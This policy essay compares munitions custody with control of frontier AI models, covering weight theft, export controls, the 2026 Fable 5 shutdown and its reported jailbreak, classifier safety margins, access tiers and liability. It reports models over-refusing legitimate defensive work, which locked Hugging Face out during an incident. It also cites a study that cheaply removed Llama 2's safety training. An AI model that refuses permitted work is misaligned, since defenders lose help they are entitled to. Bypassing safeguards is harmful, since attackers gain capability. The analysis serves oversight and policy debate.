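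In a more recent case, Peter Williams, a former executive at a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker over three years, and the company had lost $35 million. The contractor had meant the tools only for the US government and selected allies.

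Williams resembles the soldiers in the Associated Press investigation, which found that military weapons are especially vulnerable to the people who look after them. If he had stolen eight missiles from a unit's store, an honest monthly count should have exposed the first theft within weeks. Because he copied software instead, the owner had to discover that copies had been made. The prosecution may deter other insiders, but it could not restore the contractor's exclusive control of the code.

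### Published code and the open-weight lag

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it deliberately gives up custody of them, and a government that objects has few options. The United States has tried to restrict the spread of useful software before. For much of the 1990s, strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, so exporting it required the same kind of permission as exporting a weapon. In 1991, an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, and by the time they dropped the case without charges in 1996, people all over the world had the program.

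In 1994, the US State Department allowed the export of a book that printed the source code of several encryption methods, but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. Anyone abroad with the book could type in the code by hand. An export officer can stop a crate of missiles until the exporter has a licence, but stopping a disk achieves little when bookshops sell the same code in print.

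The controls did affect companies, though. Daniel Bernstein, who sued the government over the export rules, recalls in *The sins of the 90s* (cr.yp.to blog, 2024) that 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were limited to a weak system, 512-bit RSA. Companies such as RSA could also get special permission to export products with very short keys. Bernstein believes that the controls contributed to attacks by keeping security weak. He was a party to the dispute, but his account supports the fairly modest conclusion that firms that wanted to sell software openly obeyed the rules, while people who wanted strong encryption could get PGP.

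Rules against publishing weights would probably have a similar effect. Large American developers would obey them, while people who already had a copy, or could get one from a developer in another country, would carry on as before. The comparison with encryption is less useful for judging whether such rules are wise. Encryption mainly protects its users, so weakening it directly harmed the public, whereas a model that can break into networks can help attackers or defenders.

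In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of advanced models, though it exempted weights that were already public. Companies had to comply by 15 May, but according to Mondaq, the department then announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. No one learned much about whether the control would have worked. The exemption shows that the department saw little point in licensing the export of something anyone could download.

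The value of custody also depends on how soon a published model catches up. Estimates differ because researchers measure different abilities. AISI's 2025 figure of 6 to 10 months came from its own evaluations. Later that year, the research group Epoch AI used a broad index of benchmark results to estimate an average lag of about three months. The sceptics' rating of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests a gap of around half a year. Astra was released in September 2026, and AISI's view that open-weight models may match it in 2027 implies a gap of 4 to 16 months. The longer estimates are more relevant to dangerous cyber abilities than Epoch's average, because a model can match another on most benchmarks and still be much worse at breaking into a network.

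Suppose the lag for a dangerous ability is eight months. If the developer keeps the weights secure from the day of release, it delays general access to that ability by eight months. If someone steals and publishes the weights two months after release, the public loses six months in which to repair hospitals, banks and water systems. It would lose more time if the theft happened before release. If a government steals the weights and keeps them secret, most attackers gain nothing, but that government gets the ability early and the victims may not know that they need to hurry.

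Security is therefore most valuable early in a model's life, and a developer could reasonably relax it once equally dangerous weights are available for free. The Stinger missile, by contrast, entered service in 1981 and is still in Category I.

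## Vetted users and anonymous users

A developer can keep a model's weights secure and still let almost anyone use the model. Armed forces mostly limit access to missiles to people they have selected, trained and authorized. A gun crew's commander knows each member's name and record. The crew works together, so a gunner who wanted to fire at the wrong target would have to do it in front of colleagues.

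The company behind a public chatbot often knows little more about a user than an account name and a payment method. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies opened some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. If that is true, false accounts are easy to get in bulk. A chatbot company does have one advantage over the commander, because it can read what each user asks for.

In June 2026, the US government applied something close to arms-transfer rules to a model that was already on sale to the public. This is the nearest thing to a trial of such rules so far, though nobody planned it as one.

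### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could choose to show their most capable models to the government before release.

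On Thursday night, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down but gave no details of the threat.

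Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or re-export either version, or to transfer it within the country, as Axios first reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order covered everyone abroad and every foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

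The order may have been intended to shut the models down. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, even a perfect nationality check might not have kept Fable 5 running for long.

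Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions. The permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but the letter did not mention Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners, at the government's request.

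The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

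### The administration's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave a reason familiar from arms-export control. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials who spoke to journalists focused on the jailbreak. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber capabilities of the more advanced version (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). This is the most serious claim in the affair, and it comes only from the administration's side. A US official says the government also ran its own tests. Amazon has declined to discuss its findings.

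The administration also complained about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with the company for hours before turning to export controls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

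The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5, while an administration official says the company knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead anyway. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic had said openly at the launch that it probably couldn't make any model proof against every jailbreak. Anyone who approved the release on that basis had accepted safeguards that could fail.

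Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That is a better argument than the complaint about attitude, because it gives the delay a purpose. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, the conditions he listed were promises from Anthropic, and none concerned whether government networks had become harder to attack.

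Another explanation depends on a single unnamed source. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this concern in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the suspicion was well founded, it would more clearly justify searching for the intruder than banning Canadians.

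### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing special. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

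Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The best outside support for it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others handle reports of software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department technical committee. Anthropic showed her the report, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work that should never have led to an export control.

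Her explanation is that finding a flaw to repair it and finding one to exploit it are largely the same task. Both require someone to read the code, work out which part can fail and confirm with a test that it does, so for most of the job an observer couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The defender then repairs the code and reruns the test to check the repair, while the attacker turns the test into a working attack and looks for a victim.

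In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw, but only the Mythos versions could turn one into a complete automated attack. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

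Stamos also led the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick to lift the controls. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Not all of them favoured regulating AI, but if the government did regulate it, they wanted scientific evaluations, democratic rule-making, time for companies to fix problems and no more restriction than safety required.

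SC Media counted 126 signatures within days, including at least 26 from current or former chief security officers. The signatories' experience makes their support good evidence that defenders need this ability. It is much weaker evidence about what Amazon's report showed, since Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read it.

SC Media also quotes Zack Korman of the security start-up Embroidery, who said, with some justification, that the letter's statements contradicted each other. Defenders lose little by switching to other models for three weeks if those models are nearly as good as Fable 5. Losing Fable 5 matters more if it is much better, but then a weakness in its safeguards matters more too. The signatories could answer that even a small advantage is worth having in a race to fix flaws, though that is a milder claim than some in the letter.

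The published evidence better supports Anthropic and Moussouris in the technical argument about this particular report. That could change if the government published tests showing that the workaround enabled more than routine work.

### Transfer control without a known recipient

When the State Department licenses a missile sale, officials know who the buyer is. Lutnick's letter required a licence for a product that Anthropic said had hundreds of millions of users, and neither the company nor the government knew who most of them were.

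The legal tool normally applies to known recipients too. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department privately tells an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific companies that might be involved in weapons programmes. The department had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

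The department may also have lacked the power to do it. It had long told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law was inadequate. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The dispute reflects a difference from munitions, because a missile has to be delivered to its buyer, while people in 50 countries can use a hosted model whose weights stay in one building.

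Even if Anthropic had checked every customer's passport, it would have missed people who used its models through a customer's software. Businesses build hosted models into their own tools, so an engineer in Bangalore may use Fable 5 through an American employer's software without having an account. National Law Review (2026) warned companies that they might have to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the model indirectly, including through automated systems. Anthropic would have had to trust thousands of customers to do this properly, much as the United States trusts Ukraine to count its own missiles.

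Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The order would have let an American ransomware gang keep Fable 5 while taking it from a Canadian hospital's security team. The order made more sense against the danger Lutnick named, since a Chinese intelligence officer is very likely to be a Chinese national. But such an officer could probably borrow or buy an American's account, and Anthropic already barred users in China.

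The arrangement of 26 June was much closer to normal arms-transfer practice. Officials approved a list of institutions and let those institutions' foreign employees use Mythos 5. They stopped checking each person's nationality and relied on organisations they knew. This probably worked because the list had just over 100 institutions. When the department lifted the controls on Fable 5 a few days later, it set conditions for Anthropic's conduct, and the public could use the model again without a nationality check.

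The June order failed on its first night as a way to choose between users, but it worked as an emergency stop in under five hours. That would be impossible with missiles already delivered to thousands of buyers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

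Five senators made a similar request in an August letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability, and how a company could answer the evidence against it. They also worried that customers who can't predict the next shutdown will choose Chinese models. An arms exporter at least knows before shipping that a missile needs a licence, whereas Anthropic's customers learned of the shutdown on a Friday night.

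### Safeguards that don't need a name

For the general public, developers mostly replace vetting with safeguards that assess the request rather than the person. An important one is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless content or let dangerous content through, so developers have to decide which mistake they would rather make.

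Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. The company sorts cybersecurity requests roughly as follows:

| Request | Example | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Explaining what a program does | Allowed |
| Probably benign, but inside the margin | Some routine debugging | Blocked |
| Ambiguous | Looking for security flaws | Blocked |
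| Clearly harmful | Building a chain of exploits | Blocked |

The examples of benign requests are illustrative. Blocking a margin of requests whose answers would do little harm is useful because many jailbreaks are small. Someone who tricks the classifier into allowing one extra kind of request may only get answers from that margin. Munitions depots similarly leave empty ground around a magazine so that the effects of a modest accident stay on land where nobody lives.

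Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and it thinks the jailbreaks reported so far, including Amazon's, reached only minor behaviour. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, would get past this margin. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a new technique. Anthropic says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that the same centre and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. These accounts seem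 to conflict, though the researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong and still wanted them stronger.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and to some extent it did. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The consequences of a false alarm are fairly mild, since Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That may hardly matter to someone writing a spreadsheet macro, but it matters much more to someone whose job is finding flaws.

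OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because leading American models refused too many of its requests. A soldier, by contrast, would not expect to be locked out of the armoury during a raid for mentioning weapons.

This is a drawback of judging requests without knowing who makes them. A sentry at a munitions store checks a list of people who may collect crates, so he doesn't have to tell a driver from a thief by how each carries one. A classifier has no such list, and requests from attackers and defenders may be nearly identical during the work they have in common.

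Monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. A request to test a login page is unremarkable, but repeating it for 200 different hospitals is suspicious. Anthropic began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse and study new jailbreaks, although it admitted that the change caused real problems with customers. But monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered, so it is better at cutting off a persistent attacker than at preventing a quick attack.

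### A thousand among 100 million

Suppose that a public service has 100 million users and that 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier flags 99% of the malicious users and only 0.1% of everyone else. These are invented numbers, and most developers would probably be glad to have such a classifier. It would flag:

- 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 malicious users
- 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent users

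Only about 1% of the flagged users are malicious. The classifier is still useful, because a flagged user is nearly 1,000 times as likely to be malicious as a user picked at random. But a company that banned every flagged user would ban about 100 innocent people for each malicious one, and would still miss ten malicious users.

The 0.1% in this example is also harder to achieve than it looks, because it is the chance of ever wrongly flagging a given person. If a classifier instead had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each request, and the errors were independent, someone who made 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

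Suppose the developer adds a larger safety margin by making the classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 999 of the malicious users instead of 990, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1%. The classifier now flags a million innocent people, 900,000 more than before, to catch nine more malicious users. That could be a sensible trade if a false alarm means a slightly worse answer and any of the nine could shut down a hospital system, but a terrible one if a false alarm means a call to the police.

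People could review the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, 101,000 accounts would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year, which a large AI company can easily afford. If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 980 malicious users and only 100 innocent ones. But its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the innocent people on the list would include a lot of security researchers, whose requests would look just as suspicious the second time, and a reviewer would need to know who they were to clear them.

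Now suppose that 1,000 people apply by name for access to a more dangerous version of the model, and that ten of them are malicious. This is a far higher share than among the public, because a dangerous tool attracts people who want to misuse it. With the same error rates, the results look very different:

| | Public service | Named applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 10 |
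| Malicious people flagged | 990 | About 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 100,000 | About 1 |
| Share of flagged people who are malicious | About 1% | About 91% |

Most of this improvement comes from assuming that malicious people are more common among applicants than among the public. If they were equally rare in both groups, there would probably be no malicious applicants to catch, and the check would turn away one innocent person on average.

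The more dependable advantage of vetting is that the assessor has time to check each applicant properly. The assessor can call an employer, ask which network the applicant plans to test and refuse anyone who can't answer. At four hours per person, checking 1,000 applicants would occupy just over two people for a year, while checking 100 million users would occupy about 220,000. An anonymous user has access by default until the company has a reason to remove it.

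Vetting can also fail, because an approved person may later misuse their access. Peter Williams, the L3Harris executive who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, would presumably have passed such a check easily.

### Tiers of access

AI developers have begun to combine the two approaches. The public gets a model with classifiers, and organisations that pass a check get one with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's version is Project Glasswing, which had about 200 members in June. OpenAI's is Daybreak. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reports that OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers in August and gave the higher tier a more advanced cyber model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says the tiers are called Blue and Red and describes the new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as much more willing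 to help with authorised searches for flaws.

In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. The company says the new model beats GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI also added identity and account-security requirements, closer monitoring, and more frequent automatic check-ins with the company when a request involves high-risk behaviour. This follows the same principle as the munitions manual, which requires the strictest storage for the most dangerous items.

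OpenAI has since opened both tiers to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service, with GPT-6 Cyber in Red and two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in Blue. It has also given cyber models to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, as described in its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Access through a French government agency would have required a licence under the June order. OpenAI seems to share the view Commerce officials reached by the end of that month, that a user's connection to a known institution is a better safeguard than the user's nationality.

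When a developer admits an institution, the institution largely chooses the individual users. Armed forces delegate in a similar way, but a unit commander sees the crew every day and can discipline them. A developer may never meet the people at a partner organisation, let alone at its suppliers, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Daybreak now includes "thousands" of security professionals, so OpenAI's task already looks much larger than vetting a gun crew, and the people it must vet work for other organisations.

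The lists also favour defenders who are easy to check. A large bank has a security department, a legal department and staff to handle the paperwork. A small water company may have none of these, and an independent researcher may have only past work to prove good intentions. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that even the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Moussouris continued to make a similar argument after Fable 5 returned, and called for giving defenders broad access as fast as possible.

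In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A later offer through Amazon includes up to $25 million in credits at $50,000 per eligible customer, enough for 500 organisations. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, so the credits will reach only a small fraction of the places an attacker might choose.

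### Checking who rents the computers

People who download an open-weight model don't need an account with its developer, so neither a classifier on the developer's servers nor an access tier can stop them. They may still need to rent computers, and in November the Commerce Department extended identity checks to some companies that rent them. The department's export-control bureau announced a rule meant to stop companies in restricted countries from getting round chip controls by renting American chips in data centres elsewhere (BIS, 2026).

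Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The supplier is also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers indirect customers, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a middleman.

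This is a much more practical identity check than the one in June. It checks companies instead of individuals, and a data centre usually knows who its largest customers are. It also applies to physical chips, so the department does not have to decide whether using a model counts as exporting it.

However, the licence requirement applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so a restricted company could rent roughly 760 of them without a licence. That limit would seriously constrain a company training a leading model, but a criminal needs only about eight H200s to run a stolen or downloaded one-terabyte model.

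## One accountable owner and many responsible parties

Before armed forces issue a munition, they decide who will answer for the result if limits on who may hold or use it fail. When such limits fail for a general-purpose model, several companies and a user may each have made a decision that contributed to the harm, and often none of them formally accepted the risk.

### Who accepts a munition's risk

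MIL-STD-882E tells a programme how to rate a risk. It leaves the choice of who accepts that risk to separate Defense Department instructions, as AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, explains. Slides from NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, quote the instruction of January 2015, which set three levels:

| Remaining risk | Who must accept it | Must the user representative agree? |
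|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, such as the Army's top procurement official | Yes |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | Programme manager | No |

When the Department reorganised its procurement rules in 2020, it moved this rule to DoDI 5000.88, an instruction on engineering, and kept the same three levels. Some titles are changing, because the Department announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers.

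In the illustrative entry for the M795 shell, the TNT filling was rated a Serious risk, so a program executive officer would have to accept it and the users would have to agree. The redesigned shell was rated a Medium risk, which the programme manager could accept alone. The easier approval rewards engineers for making a shell safer, but it also gives a programme a reason to understate a probability by rating it Improbable instead of Remote.

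The user representative is a command or agency that speaks for the people exposed to the hazard, such as gun crews. MIL-STD-882E requires the representative to be at the same level as the official who accepts the risk, so a senior procurement official can't simply overrule a captain. The people in danger therefore have a kind of veto over the worst risks, which their superiors exercise for them.

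A risk acceptance covers only one configuration, one way of operating and one environment, according to 2012 slides from NDIA. The same hazard may need several acceptances, for example one before a test firing and another before the shell goes to units.

### When the maker does not pay

The official who accepts a risk doesn't have to compensate the people it harms, and the manufacturer may not have to either. In 1983, a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during training. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued United Technologies, whose Sikorsky division had built the helicopter, and argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000.

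In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

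The court sent the case back so the appeals court could confirm that it had applied this test. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat performance, and that the choice belongs to the government. If contractors had to pay for such choices, they would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost anyway. The court included the third condition because contractors might otherwise keep quiet about dangers to protect themselves.

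Under an earlier ruling, members of the armed forces generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. A family in the Boyles' position may therefore have nobody to sue, even if officials knowingly approved the hatch. The single owner of a munition answers much more to superiors than to victims.

The developer of an ordinary commercial model would struggle to use this defence. The government has not approved precise specifications for the model's behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could write them for a system that answers any request. A contract that allows "any lawful use" covers what the buyer may do with the model and leaves its design to the developer. The defence would fit better if a developer had trained a model to a defence agency's detailed requirements.

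### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a developer offers a capable model through a cloud company. A security firm trains it further (fine-tunes it) on thousands of reports of break-ins, and the new version refuses fewer requests. Another company connects this version to network-scanning tools and sells the product to businesses that want to test their own defences. One customer uses it to attack a hospital and shuts down the patient records.

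| Party | How it could have prevented the attack | Risk it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | By testing what fine-tuning does to the refusals, or not offering it for this model | The original model's, under its own safety policy |
| Cloud host | By checking customers and cutting off suspicious activity | None formally, though its contract forbids illegal use |
| Fine-tuner | By keeping refusals for targets that have not given permission, and retesting | Probably none |
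| Product company | By demanding proof that the customer controls the network | Perhaps a business risk, which its terms of sale pass to the customer |
| User | By not attacking the hospital | None on anyone else's behalf |

The user is most to blame, and Howard would hold the user liable but usually not the toolmaker. But the product company could probably have prevented the attack most easily, by asking the customer to place a code on the network before the scan began. A hospital's own staff could easily do this, but an outsider could not.

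The blame shifts if the customer meant no harm. Suppose the customer asked for a test of its own network and the agent got into the hospital's. The product company would then be the obvious party to hold accountable, because it decided what the agent could reach. The developer may share the blame if it knew from testing that the model tended to go outside the scope of its task.

The developer accepted the risk of a model that refused more requests than the fine-tuned version. Under the munitions rule, an official would have had to decide again whether to accept the risk after the fine-tuning. In the example, the fine-tuner and the product company each seem to have assumed that the developer had dealt with the risk.

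Like a gun crew, the hospital is exposed to the danger, but it had no representative in the decision and did not know anyone was making one. A developer can't ask every possible victim for consent. Only a public body with the power to object could speak for them before a release.

### How the law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. In the hospital example, the developer is the provider of the model, the product company is the provider of a system, and a business customer is a deployer.

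Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Deployers have duties mainly when they use systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants. They will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The network scanner would probably not count as high-risk. A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or giving another system a new purpose that makes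 it high-risk.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out how much computing its training took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

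Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the Commission's threshold. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one chip and a budget of under $200. A chip that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second performs 3.6 × 10²¹ in 1,000 hours, about a thousandth of the threshold. The rule spares thousands of small firms paperwork for harmless changes, but it measures the size of a modification, which is a poor guide to its danger. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at first.

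The American state laws concentrate on the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

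Neither state requires an outside official to accept the risk before a developer releases a model. New York's original bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban. Cloud hosts, product companies and small fine-tuners have almost no duties under either law.

California counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer's plan might not cover an attack on one hospital. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. When a developer and an army disagree about what a model may do, they have to settle it by contract or in court.

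### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic kept more control over Claude Gov, the version of its model Claude for national security users, than a manufacturer keeps over a delivered missile, but less than a developer keeps over a model it hosts. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over the limits the company had put on Claude Gov.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

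On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

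The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that voters can remove a president but did not choose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

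The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would work when needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either ban. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

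Anthropic replied that it knew its models' limits better than the buyer did. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, told it that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

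The first of these points closely resembles the warning that the contractor defence requires. A helicopter maker that knows a hatch may jam is supposed to tell the government, which can then accept the risk. Anthropic gave the warning but refused to let the government accept the risk. The surveillance ban is harder to defend as engineering advice, because it rests at least partly on a view of what the law ought to forbid.

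The evidence about who controlled the model mostly favoured Anthropic. Once Claude Gov was running on Pentagon systems, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users typed, and the two bans depended on the contract alone. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before approving it. In daily use, Claude Gov was therefore much closer to a delivered missile than to a hosted chatbot. By contrast, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

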